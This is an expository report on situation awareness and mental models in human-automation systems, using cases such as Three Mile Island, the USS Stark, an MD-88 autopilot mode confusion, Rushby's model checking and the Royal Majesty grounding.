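# Situation awareness and mental models in human-automation systems

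## How a commander's picture of the outside world is built

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, situation awareness means a person's understanding of what is happening in the system or place they are responsible for. It is hardest to maintain when the person cannot observe that system or place directly. The captain of a submerged submarine and the crew of a reactor control room both rely on displays and on what colleagues tell them. They can hold a wrong belief about the world outside for a long time, even when their instruments are working.

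In the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, the turbine and reactor had shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off rising pressure in the cooling circuit. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the control-room instruments indicated that it was closed, and the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. The lamp they relied on showed only whether the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that works it, had power. When the power went off, the lamp went out, and the operators took the valve to be shut. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts the lack of a position indicator among the root causes, since a signal commanding a valve to close does not show that it has closed.

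An *operator* is a person who monitors or controls a system through instruments, and a *commander* is an operator who also decides for others. *Automation* is equipment that does work a person could do, such as gathering and sorting data, recommending an action, or taking it. *Ground truth* is the actual state of the outside world, regardless of what sensors or people report. At Three Mile Island, the ground truth was that the valve was open. A *mental model* is a person's lasting understanding of how something works, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. The operators' mental model of their panel included the rule that a dark lamp meant a shut valve. A person's *picture* is what they believe about the situation at a given moment, and the operators' picture was that the valve was shut. Their faulty mental model produced this false picture, but a picture can also be false when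 the mental model is correct. An operator who understood the lamp perfectly could still have glanced at the wrong lamp.

*Mind set* means the expectations and priorities a person has before seeing the evidence in a situation. A crew expecting an attack and a crew expecting a quiet night have different mind sets when the same unknown aircraft appears.

Researchers do not always distinguish a picture from a mental model. Shattuck, Miller and Miller (2007) note in *Using the Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to Assess Network Centric Warfare* that people sometimes use "mental model" to mean comprehension of the current situation, which this report calls a picture.

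### From the world to the commander in six stages

Nita Lewis Miller of the Naval Postgraduate School and Lawrence Shattuck, then at West Point, devised the Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to trace data from the outside world to a decision-maker's mind. ("Situated" cognition is thinking in a particular setting, among tools and other people.) The idea came out of an Army war game at Fort Knox. Shattuck and colleagues recall that some analysts there studied the technology and others studied the people, and that the two groups meant different things by "situation awareness". Engineers tended to compare the world with what the sensors had detected, while psychologists compared it with what people believed and left out the equipment in between.

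*Extending Naturalistic Decision Making to Complex Organizations* (Shattuck and Miller, 2006) gives the fullest account of the model, which joins three technological stages to three human ones. The technological stages are everything in the environment, what the sensors detect, and what the local display shows. The human stages are what the decision-maker perceives, comprehends and projects.

A contact is any object that a ship's sensors pick up. Suppose a frigate's contact is a small coastal tanker, ten miles away at night and heading towards the frigate. The tanker's master plans to turn away towards a harbour in fifteen minutes.

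All of that is ground truth, the first stage, and it includes the master's intention. This stage can't contain errors because it is the world itself. Investigators can read ground truth off the computer in a simulation, but in real operations they have to reconstruct it afterwards, and the result is imperfect. Few real incidents come with a detailed record, but for a 2006 field exercise in California, in which small drones searched for four vehicles, Shattuck and colleagues used satellite trackers to record the position of every vehicle and drone once a second.

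At the second stage, the frigate's radar may miss the tanker because there are too few sensors to cover the area, or because the radar is not sensitive enough for this kind of object, has broken down, or is in the wrong *mode*. A mode is one of several states of a machine, and the same input or display means something different in each. Or the radar may detect the tanker, but its software may classify her as a warship. A flawed algorithm or deliberate enemy deception can cause this mistake.

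Before anything appears on the display, software merges the reports of several sensors into a *track*, the computer's running record of one detected object, filed under a track number. If the tanker passes close to a naval patrol boat, the software may attach the patrol boat's identity to the tanker's position. Display filters can cause errors that are harder to notice. If the watch has hidden slow merchant traffic to clear the screen, the crew won't see the tanker on the display, even though the ship's computer has recorded it correctly.

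*A Process Tracing Approach to the Investigation of Situated Cognition* (Shattuck and Miller, 2004) describes an Army simulation in which four soldiers worked in a mock-up of a command post, each with two monitors. In one 90-minute session the software generated 9,600 alerts, and the soldiers' own settings kept the vast majority off their screens. Shattuck and Miller later reported that only a few hundred alerts ever appeared, many of them on several workstations at once, while thousands appeared on none. Some of the hidden alerts were important, but the 2004 paper does not count how many. Four soldiers with two weeks' training are also a weak basis for estimating a general rate. The alerts were missing because the soldiers had sensibly tried to reduce clutter, not because of jamming or equipment failure, and a screen with alerts filtered out can look the same as one with no alerts to show.

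Everything after the display happens in people, and here the model has its "lenses", one in front of each human stage. Shattuck and Miller liken them loosely to the psychologist Brunswik's 1947 account of how people infer events from cues. Each lens holds the same six things:

- a person's lasting traits and passing states, such as fatigue
- social factors, from small-group dynamics to culture
- the local context
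- the plan
- the general guidelines that apply where the plan is silent
- experience

The lens in front of perception directs attention, the next shapes how data become information, and the last guides the step from the present to the future. "Mind set" is not a term in the model, but it would belong in the lenses.

The watchstander may therefore fail to perceive the tanker even when it is on the screen. A watchstander whose orders concern aircraft looks for aircraft, and notices a slow surface symbol only if it flashes or sounds an alarm. The pace of the work matters too. One soldier in the Army simulation shifted his attention 60 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 16 seconds. Shattuck and Miller infer that he was processing each item rather shallowly. That is plausible, but a count of shifts does not measure understanding, and an expert may need only a glance.

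Colleagues' reports also enter at this point, after the display and before the first lens. Colleagues can report a perception ("new contact to the north-east"), a comprehension ("she's a warship") or a projection ("she's going to cut across our bow"). The difference matters because a captain who hears "a warship is closing" receives someone else's conclusion, including any mistakes that person made. He may discount it if he has found the speaker unreliable before, but he usually cannot examine the data behind it.

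Members of a team may also start from different data. Miller, Miller and Shattuck (2007), in *Red Force Interaction in Situated Cognition*, point out that team members' pictures can begin to differ at the sensors if they do not share sensor output, or only at perception if they all have the same displays.

A commander can perceive the facts correctly and still connect them into a false picture at the fifth stage, comprehension. Suppose the captain has correctly perceived the tanker's position, her course towards him and her silence on the radio. These facts fit both a merchant ship with an inattentive watch and an attacker. The model's diagram shows the decision-maker's comprehension inside a larger, shapeless outline, which represents all the other ways of connecting the same data.

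The last stage is projection, where the range of possibilities widens further because the future is less certain than the present. Suppose the captain expects the tanker to be alongside within the hour, but it will turn for harbour instead. His picture of the present could be entirely correct and his projection still wrong, because the turn is only an intention, which radar cannot detect. These three human stages correspond to the three levels in Mica Endsley's standard definition of situation awareness.

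### Feedback, and why a wrong picture can hold

The sequence so far runs in one direction, but a commander's decisions also affect its earlier stages. A captain who thinks he is under threat may change course, which alters ground truth. He may send up a helicopter, which changes what the sensors detect, or bring back the hidden merchant traffic, which changes the display. Shattuck and Miller draw loops from comprehension and from projection back to every earlier stage. Through these loops the commander can find out that he is wrong, as when the helicopter crew sees that the supposed threat is a tanker.

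Other loops run back to the lenses and can make matters worse. A commander who believes an enemy is out there starts looking for data that confirm it and stops attending to the rest, so the belief shapes its own evidence. The model doesn't specify which loop prevails. In general, that must depend on whether the captain sends the helicopter before or after he has made up his mind.

Shattuck and Miller also separate accuracy from certainty. A decision-maker can be sure or unsure, whether his picture is accurate or wrong. Doubt gives a captain a reason to check, but a captain who is wrong and sure has no such reason. Gaps in his sensor coverage do not prompt him to check either, because he generally does not know where they are. An incomplete picture can still be accurate enough to act on if the sensors happen to sample the right things.

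The boundaries between the model's stages are less clear than its diagram suggests. In one worked example, a commander moves a drone to get a better look at an enemy unit. In 2006 Shattuck and Miller treated that decision as a loop back to the sensors, but a year later Shattuck and colleagues treated it as a loop back to the environment. Either reading is defensible, since a drone is both a sensor and part of the environment. Two careful investigators could therefore assign the same event to different stages, which is a reason to use the six stages as a checklist for finding errors rather than as a measuring instrument.

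### Lost data and altered data

Data can be lost or altered on the way to the commander. Miller and Shattuck's *Applying a Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to the Investigation of Mishaps* makes a similar distinction, attributing errors to erroneous data spreading through a system or to data failing to spread. Data about the tanker are lost if the radar never detects it or the merchant-traffic filter hides it, and altered if the software labels it a warship. An enemy can cause either problem deliberately, by jamming to block data or by using decoys to introduce data that correspond to nothing or to something harmless.

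The distinction between lost and altered data matters in practice because the remedies differ. More sensors and fewer filters help against loss, but they may do nothing about a wrong label. If every display on the ship draws on the same track, a wider network only spreads the wrong label to more people. Altered data is also harder to notice, because an altered track looks exactly like a correct one, while lost data leaves a blank that a cautious officer may wonder about.

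Both occurred in the attack on the USS Stark, a US Navy frigate, in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987. An Iraqi fighter hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 of the crew. Miller and Shattuck (2004), in *A Process Model of Situated Cognition in Military Command and Control*, traced the attack stage by stage, focusing on the ship's *combat information center* (CIC), the room where the crew display and interpret sensor data and report them to the captain.

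At 19:55 an American radar aircraft was tracking an unknown plane some 200 miles away. The radar aircraft's system tentatively identified the plane as a Mirage fighter and automatically labelled it "friendly", and the label passed to the Stark's displays. Bad weather had cut the ship's own radar range from 100 miles to 70. The operator of the receiver that warns of hostile radar had turned off its audible alarms. At 20:58 the fighter turned towards the ship. The CIC crew saw the turn on their displays but did not take it as a sign of hostile intent. At 21:05 the pilot turned directly at the Stark. The displays showed this turn too, but the crew did not notice it. Two minutes later he fired from 22.5 nautical miles. The sensors did not detect the launch and perhaps could not have. A lookout on deck saw it and told the bridge, but the missile struck before his report reached the CIC.

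By the same account, the crew knew that an Iraqi fighter was in the air, so the label "friendly" did not hide whose aircraft it was. The United States was siding with Iraq in its war with Iran, and the officer in charge of the CIC, who had missed two intelligence briefings about the danger of a mistaken Iraqi attack, said later that he had not expected one. Miller and Shattuck attribute the crew's belief to relations between the two countries and "possibly" to the label. They are right to hedge, because their trace shows where the crew's picture departed from ground truth but does not establish which departures mattered most, or whether a crew with a correct label and the same expectations would have acted differently.

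Whenever a commander's picture is false, it is hard to tell whether the error came from the sensor, the display, the machine's interpretation, a colleague's report or the commander's own expectation. In the case of the Stark, there is some evidence for all five. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, and in 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville collided with the Japanese vessel Ehime Maru. These two cases allow a sharper test because in each the ship's own equipment held correct data that the people deciding did not use.

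## Mental models and cognitive maps

An echo sounder shows a ship's officer one number, the depth of water under the ship. To judge whether that depth is dangerous, the officer must already know how quickly the bottom rises in these waters, how long the ship takes to stop, and whether the sounder measures from the keel or the surface. Psychologists call this kind of standing knowledge a "cognitive map" or a "mental model." The first term came from experiments with rats in mazes, and the second grew from a comparison between the brain and calculating machines.

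### Maps of places and maps of causes

A *cognitive map* is an internal representation of how places, objects or causes are related, which a person or animal uses to navigate among them. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, popularized the term with *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). Tolman thought that a rat in a maze learns where things are as well as which responses to make. Many psychologists of his day held that the rat learns the maze as a chain of responses, such as a left turn at one corner and a right turn at the next.

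In an experiment Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, one group of rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food at the end. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food there, and by the next day these rats were making about as few errors as rats that had found food from the start. They had evidently been learning the layout all along and used it once they had a reason to.

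In the more famous experiment, from 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to cross a round table and follow an alley that turned several times before it reached food. They then blocked the alley and opened eighteen straight paths that fanned out from the table. Remembering the sequence of turns would not help a rat choose among these paths, but knowing the direction of the food would. About 36 per cent of the rats chose the path that ended a few inches from the old entrance to the food box, far more than chose any other path.

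This result is weaker than its fame suggests. A lamp shone near the food, so the rats may simply have run towards the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, notes that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies and that the findings on cognitive maps have never been simple. It cites one researcher who considers the concept no longer useful and another who wants psychologists to stop assuming that mammals form such maps. Tolman may also have meant less by the term than his later readers did. Philosophers and psychologists often credit his 1948 paper with founding the study of mental representations, but *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that this reading badly distorts it.

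Tolman distinguished narrow "strip" maps, which cover a single route, from broad maps of the surroundings. This distinction is useful regardless of how rats actually represent space. A strip map works until something blocks the route or the traveller starts from somewhere else. Tolman thought that too much repetition of one path, too few cues and very strong motivation or frustration all narrow the map. He was openly speculating when he extended this from rats to people, but a crew that sails the same route every week does get plenty of the repetition he described.

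In *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod moved the term further from geography, using "cognitive map" to mean a diagram of what someone believes about causes. Each concept is a point, and arrows connect the points. An arrow has a plus sign if the person believes that more of the first concept leads to more of the second, and a minus sign if they believe it leads to less. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the effect along that path.

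Suppose a captain believes that a radio warning makes an approaching pilot more aware of the ship (plus), and that an aware pilot is less likely to keep coming (minus). The product of these signs is minus, so by this path a warning should discourage the approach. Suppose he also believes that a warning angers a hostile pilot (plus), and that an angry pilot is more likely to keep coming (plus). The product along this path is plus. Because the two paths have opposite signs, the captain can't predict the warning's overall effect from the map until he decides which effect is stronger.

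Axelrod and his colleagues drew cognitive maps from records of what officials had said, including a British committee's discussions of Persia in 1918. They found very few loops, meaning that the speakers seldom described an effect that acted back on its own cause. This may reflect how officials argue in meetings rather than how they think, since a speaker who wants to win a point has little reason to complicate it.

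### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) divides prediction into three steps. To predict that a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds it, an engineer translates the external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into events.

Machines of Craik's time could do the same. His examples include the "predictor" of an anti-aircraft gun and Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds together oscillations of different frequencies to closely follow the water level at a given place. The tide predictor has a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, by which Craik meant that it works in the same way in the aspects under consideration, even though it looks nothing like the sea. He proposed that the nervous system also models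 reality in this way, so that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

Craik called this a hypothesis and said he had little physiological evidence for it. His remarks on how models fail have held up better. He argued that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. He also warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct kinds of thing or event. The dark lamp at Three Mile Island did this, since it could mean that the valve was shut or that it was stuck open.

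According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction from a website devoted to the modern theory, Craik still believed that human reasoning relied on verbal rules. Philip Johnson-Laird dropped that assumption in his book *Mental Models* (1983). On his account, people reason by imagining a situation in which what they have heard is true, drawing a conclusion from it, and then looking for another situation that fits the same facts but contradicts the conclusion.

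Suppose a lookout reports that a ferry and a trawler are both to the left of a buoy. Is the ferry to the left of the trawler? Someone who imagines the order ferry, trawler, buoy will answer yes. But the order trawler, ferry, buoy also fits the report, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The theory predicts that people will find problems harder when they have to hold several arrangements in mind, and experiments by Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne supported this. Their subjects were given short verbal puzzles, not a ship to run, but any watch officer could also make the error of stopping at the first arrangement that fits.

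### Three things that share a name

Johnson-Laird's models are short-lived. A person builds one out of the facts at hand and discards it when the problem is solved. That makes it closer to a picture than to Craik's lasting knowledge of how bridges behave. An operator at sea needs all of the following, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right:

- a model of the outside world, such as how a current sets across a shoal or how a merchant ship behaves near a harbour
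- a model of the machine, such as where a navigation receiver gets its positions and what it does when the signal fails
- a picture of the present moment, such as "we are in the middle of the shipping lane"

The remedy depends on this difference. An officer who has never learned how the current runs needs a better chart or a pilot who knows the coast. If he misunderstands his receiver, he needs training or a receiver that is easier to understand. None of these would help an officer who simply looked at the wrong display. "The crew had a bad mental model" can describe any of these problems, so an investigator who writes it hasn't yet identified what went wrong.

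### Useful falsehoods

Donald Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and aircraft controls, some of them closely and others only informally. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) reports that people's mental models of these devices were incomplete and unstable. People forgot details, mixed up similar devices, and had little ability to "run" a model in their heads to see what would happen.

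In his calculator studies, Norman asked experienced users to think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each new problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. One said that sometimes a press "doesn't register". Another wrote her partial results on paper because she was afraid of wiping the memory by mistake. Norman calls some of these habits superstitions, and several users used the word for their own behavior.

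Norman does not think users are foolish for pressing CLEAR too often. The extra presses take almost no effort, work on every calculator, and spare users from remembering what each machine requires. He thinks a mental model "need not be technically accurate" but must be functional. Similarly, Craik's tide predictor leaves out nearly everything about the sea but still gives the height of the tide.

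The calculator users had false models but were safe because they erred toward doing extra work and knew they were unsure. A false model becomes dangerous when it omits something that changes the result of an action the operator is likely to take, and he has no easily visible sign of the omission. Long success makes this worse because, if the omitted condition arises once in a thousand voyages, the operator's experience on the other 999 supports his model.

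### Modes and automation surprises

Machines with modes often create such conditions. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another. *Automation surprise* is a broader term for any case in which an automated system behaves differently than its operator's mental model predicts.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whose papers include *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), studied these problems among airline pilots in the early 1990s. Older machines changed mode when someone moved a switch, but the flight computers they examined could also change mode without a command from the pilot, for example on reaching a set altitude. Pilots therefore had to follow what the computer was doing as well as remember their own commands, and they often had gaps in their knowledge of the less common modes.

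A NASA study from the same period documented one such surprise in detail. Twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and Everett Palmer described five cases in which the aircraft strayed from its altitude. Rushby (2002) retells one of them in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The autopilot had several climbing modes, and the pilot could also arm an altitude limit, which governed where the aircraft stopped climbing. The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the limit, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Just above 4,000 feet he switched to a different climbing mode. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to enter a levelling-off mode by itself. This disarmed the limit, since the levelling-off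 mode would now stop the climb. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the climb-rate wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, leaving no armed limit to stop the climb.

As the aircraft climbed through its altitude limit of 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and it levelled out at about 5,500 feet. The limit had in fact armed and then disarmed itself, and the only warning on the panel was that the letters ALT had vanished from a small window. In a simple mental model, an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude, so if the aircraft flies through it, the limit was never armed. The captain explained the surprise using the same model that had produced it.

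### Running the machine and the model together

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asked whether a computer could find such traps before a pilot did. His method represents both the machine and the pilot's mental model as *state machines*. A state machine is a list of the conditions something can be in, with rules for which event moves it from one condition to another. The table below shows a simplified autopilot, with all the climbing modes merged into one.

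| State of the autopilot | If the aircraft nears the set altitude | If the pilot selects a climb rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, limit armed | Goes to levelling off, limit disarmed | No change |
| Levelling off, limit disarmed | No change | Goes to climbing, limit disarmed |
| Climbing, limit disarmed | No change | No change |

The pilot's model is simpler and has two states, "the aircraft will stop at the set altitude" and "it will not". Neither event in the table changes the state. In his model, a new climb rate affects how the aircraft gets to 5,000 feet but not whether it stops there.

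At the start, the autopilot is climbing with the limit armed, and the pilot correctly believes the aircraft will stop climbing. As the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the autopilot switches to levelling off. The pilot's model has no such state, but this is harmless because the aircraft will still stop, as he expects. The mismatch arises when he then selects a climb rate. The autopilot moves to the bottom row, where nothing will stop the climb, but the pilot still believes the aircraft will stop.

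This mismatch takes two events to reach, and a person could find it by hand. Real systems have too many combinations of states to check that way, so Rushby gave the rules to Murφ, a program from Stanford that works through every reachable combination and prints the sequence of events that leads to a mismatch. He had it check that the pilot believed the limit applied exactly when the limit was armed or the autopilot was levelling off. Murφ found the captain's error in 0.24 seconds.

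The later results are better evidence for the method, because the captain's error was already known. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same autopilot by hand and proposed a repair that kept the limit armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby added their repair to his version, and Murφ found a mismatch they had not reported. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its present height during the climb, the repaired system cancelled the limit, which he would have no reason to expect. Rushby fixed this, and Murφ found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the limit button again while the aircraft was levelling off would believe he had cancelled the level-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the program searched all seven remaining states and found no error. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might cause other problems.

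Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. Mismatches appeared everywhere. He then added a light that was on exactly when the limit was armed, and had the pilot check it before each action. The pilot could again predict the result of every action.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related check in the same years, with more attention to the display and the manual. They asked whether someone who knew everything in both could do the task reliably. If the same action with the same display can lead to two different results, depending on something the operator can't see, even someone who knows the manual perfectly has to guess. It would be unfair to call a wrong guess "pilot error." Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found such a situation in an autopilot then in use.

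In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe formal verification as a proof about an "appropriately scaled" model of a system, so the proof does not cover anything the analyst leaves out of the model. Rushby admits that he does not know whether his rules match the real MD-88 autopilot. His modeled pilot also never gets tired, distracted or overloaded unless someone writes a rule for it. A simulator with a real pilot has none of these faults, but it can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences, so Rushby offers his check as an addition to such trials.

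### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where her officers thought she was. Nobody was hurt. Most of what follows comes from the fullest account, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

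The ship could find her position by radio using GPS, which relied on satellites, or the older Loran-C, which relied on stations on land. An autopilot compared the GPS position with the programmed route and steered to correct for wind and current. After the ship dropped off the harbour pilot at about 12:30 on 9 June, the navigator compared the positions from the two systems and found them within about a mile of each other.

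About twenty minutes later the GPS failed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line puts the failure about 52 minutes into the voyage. Degani's book chapter on the accident describes the antenna cable as running loose across the roof of the bridge, and the causal analysis by Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) notes that the cable was later found to have come away from the antenna. The receiver kept running but switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from her last known position, course and speed. Dead reckoning cannot detect sideways drift from wind or current, so from then on the positions the autopilot used to correct for drift did not include any.

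Seventeen miles in a day and a half is an average of half a knot, too slow for anybody to feel. The displays showed the ship following her route almost perfectly. When the master checked on the last evening, the equipment showed her within 200 metres of the intended track.

Rushby's framing of the problem fits this case well. The receiver had two states, satellite and dead reckoning, and the loss of the antenna switched it from the first to the second. The position numbers looked the same in both. The receiver sounded a brief alarm and showed the letters DR and SOL, but it was in the chart room behind the bridge, so the officers probably could not hear the alarm, according to the NTSB. The installer had not connected the louder external alarm that was available.

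The autopilot got no better information than the crew. The receiver labeled each message with its source, but the NTSB found that the label was "GP", for GPS, in both GPS and dead-reckoning modes. The industry standard had no label for dead reckoning because the body that wrote it had not considered receivers that could use both methods. The same symbol therefore stood for two distinct things, which Craik had warned against half a century earlier.

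The officers knew that GPS could fail. The chief officer called Loran-C a backup in case it malfunctioned, and the second officer took the same view and did not use Loran-C to check the GPS. But a backup used this way helps only someone who knows that the main system has failed. Their practice suggests that they thought of the receiver as either working or obviously broken, when it was in a third condition, dead reckoning. This is an inference from what they did and said. They may well have known about dead reckoning and simply never looked at the receiver closely enough to see the letters indicating it. In that case, their mental model of the receiver was adequate, and only their understanding of the current situation was wrong.

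The chief officer testified that he did compare the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day, and that they differed by about a mile. His testimony is hard to accept as it stands, because if the drift was steady, the ship was by then about 14 miles off her route, and a working Loran-C should have shown it.

The crew had several chances to correct their mental model from what was visible outside the ship or on radar. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target about where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, but it was a different buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and when the master asked whether the ship had passed the entrance buoy, he said yes without mentioning that he had identified it only by radar. After dark the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The second officer acknowledged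 the reports but did nothing, and nobody told the master. When the master asked about the next buoy, the second officer said he had seen it.

The ship had one more safeguard, an alarm for shallow water. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the crew had left it set to zero instead of three metres after Bermuda, so it did not sound as the ship crossed two shoals before the last one.

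The NTSB's finding of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" on automation first, then their training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. An unnoticed mode change explains how the false picture started, but not why it lasted for more than thirty hours, through a misidentified buoy and unexplained lights. It lasted because of how the officers used their evidence. A perfect understanding of the receiver would have saved the ship, but so would a careful look at the Loran-C.

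### Can anyone know what model a person had?

The Royal Majesty case also shows a weakness in the concept of mental models. Nobody has seen a mental model. An investigator sees that a crew ignored a second position system, concludes that their model did not include the possibility of a silent failure, and then cites that model as the reason they ignored the system. This explanation is circular, and because any behaviour would fit some model, it risks being empty.

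Norman distinguishes the machine, the user's mental model of it, and the scientist's conception of that mental model, which is a model of a model. He says scientists have to experiment with users to find out what their mental models actually are. Having users think aloud helps because it gives evidence apart from the error itself, though people can also invent reasons for habitual actions.

A stronger reply is to predict something new. Setting aside the question of the lamp, Tolman's blocked maze did this, because a map and a chain of turns led to different predictions about a situation the rats had never met. An even better test is to give people a model and see what changes. In 1984 David Kieras and Susan Bovair taught two groups to operate an unfamiliar control panel. One group learned only the procedures, and the other first learned how the device worked inside. The second group learned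 the procedures faster, remembered them better and found shortcuts more often. Because the experimenters had taught the model themselves, they avoided the circular reasoning of inferring it from the behaviour they wanted to explain, although they tested only a simple panel in a laboratory.

Rushby looks for designs that make mistakes likely, and he does not need to know any operator's actual mental model to do this. It is enough to test the machine against a model that a sensible person might hold, taken from the training manual or suggested by specialists. If the machine and this model diverge, the design deserves attention whether or not any particular pilot thinks that way. If even the simplest adequate model needs a great many states, the machine may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. This seems to me a sound approach to engineering, but it does not try to explain why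 a given crew acted as it did.

Mental models are hardest to infer in accident investigations, because an accident happens once, the investigator knows the outcome, and the people involved have reasons to remember their beliefs as more sensible than they were. A claim about a crew's mental model is therefore strongest when evidence recorded before the accident supports it, such as a training manual, a standing order or an earlier mistake of the same kind.

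## Situation awareness: definition, measurement and dispute

The officers of the Royal Majesty knew that wind and current push a ship sideways, but on the evening of 10 June 1995 they did not know how far their own ship had drifted. They had a sound mental model of the sea but poor *situation awareness*. The term is one of the most widely used in human factors, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether the concept explains anything.

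Situation awareness seemed to mean something different to almost everyone at a conference on the subject in Orlando in February 1993, according to Gilson, Garland and Koonce (1994) in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*. The volume's opening paper, by the air traffic control specialist Lloyd Hitchcock, lists definitions that include a pilot's knowledge of his surroundings, a skill and a "sixth sense". More than twenty years later, *State-of-Science*, a review of research on individuals, teams and systems, still found no universally accepted definition.

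### Endsley's three levels

Most researchers start from the definition that Mica Endsley, an American engineer, set out in 1995. By her definition, people have situation awareness to the extent that they perceive the relevant elements around them (level 1), understand what those elements mean (level 2) and can predict what those elements will do in the near future (level 3).

Suppose an air traffic controller has told a jet to descend to 8,000 feet. A smaller aircraft is flying level at 7,000 feet on a route that crosses the jet's, and the controller must keep the two at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. Her display shows the jet at 7,800 feet and still descending. At level 1, she notices the number and the downward arrow beside it. At level 2, she understands that the jet has gone below its assigned height and that the gap is now too small. At level 3, she works out that the jet is losing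 1,000 feet a minute and will reach 7,000 feet in about 50 seconds, close to where the routes cross.

She can fail at any of these levels. She may be looking at another part of the screen (level 1), read "7,800" but forget that she said 8,000 (level 2), or understand the problem but expect the pilot to level off at once (level 3). In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley sorted the awareness errors in a set of aviation incident reports and placed about three quarters at level 1. In most of these, someone had not noticed or had not received the data.

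Endsley's account of why people fail begins with limited attention. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990) describes how airline pilots take in information through the windows, the instruments, their colleagues, the radio and their sense of motion, while several tasks compete for their attention. The controller has a similar problem with a dozen aircraft on her screen, because looking at one leaves less time for the others.

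Working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once, is the next limit. A trainee who tries to hold every aircraft's height and clearance in working memory has little room left to work out what will happen next. An experienced controller relies more on mental models in long-term memory. She knows how a jet of this type descends, so she needs only a few numbers to predict where it will be in two minutes. She also uses these models to fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that an aircraft cleared to 8,000 feet will stop there. The defaults save effort and are usually right, but this one could keep her from noticing if the jet does not stop.

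Goals determine which information counts as relevant. If the controller is trying to shorten a queue of arrivals, she watches the spacing between aircraft on the approach more closely than the crossing traffic. An alarm or a strange number can also make her switch to a new goal. Endsley thinks that good operators alternate between looking for the information their goals require and responding to the data.

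Some critics read the three levels as a fixed sequence, in which a person must finish perceiving before she can understand. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley rejects both this reading and the idea that her model places all awareness in working memory. The controller could estimate the jet's present height from its last known height and rate of descent without looking at it again, in which case projection (level 3) would supply information usually gained through perception (level 1).

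Situation awareness in this sense is a state of knowledge, separate from any decision based on it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, also stresses that awareness is distinct from choice or action. The controller might understand the conflict perfectly and still turn the jet the wrong way, or she might miss it without harm because the jet's pilot notices. Endsley's term is more like a rating of how well an operator's picture of the situation covers what the task requires.

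### The bubble, and awareness spread across a team

US Navy crews referred to situation awareness as "having the bubble". An officer who has the bubble has combined the sensor reports, the state of the ship's weapons and the movements of other vessels into a single coherent picture. Karlene Roberts and Denise Rousseau used the phrase in the title of a 1989 paper on organizations that rarely fail, and Gene Rochlin, who studied aircraft carriers with Roberts, used it in his writing on how expert operators work.

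The bubble describes how the situation feels to the person in charge, who can tell when the pieces stop fitting together and can ask for help. This difference from Endsley's concept matters for accidents because a false picture may fit together very well. An officer can then feel that he has the bubble when his situation awareness, in Endsley's sense, is poor.

Hitchcock had heard of overworked air traffic controllers "losing the bubble", but he doubted that people often have no idea what is happening. He argued that faulty awareness causes far more problems than a complete lack of it. The grounding of the Royal Majesty supports his argument. Her officers had a clear and detailed but mistaken belief about where the ship was, so "loss of awareness" describes their state poorly.

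In 2006, the British ergonomist Neville Stanton and his colleagues moved further from Endsley's view with *distributed situation awareness*. They locate awareness in the whole system of people and equipment, so no single member needs to have all of it. In the controller's case, the radar computer holds the jet's height, a paper or electronic strip records the height she assigned, and a colleague knows which aircraft will arrive next. Stanton's group asks whether each piece of information reaches the person or device that needs it in time. Team members' pictures of the situation must be compatible but need not be identical, since a controller and a pilot use the same height for different purposes.

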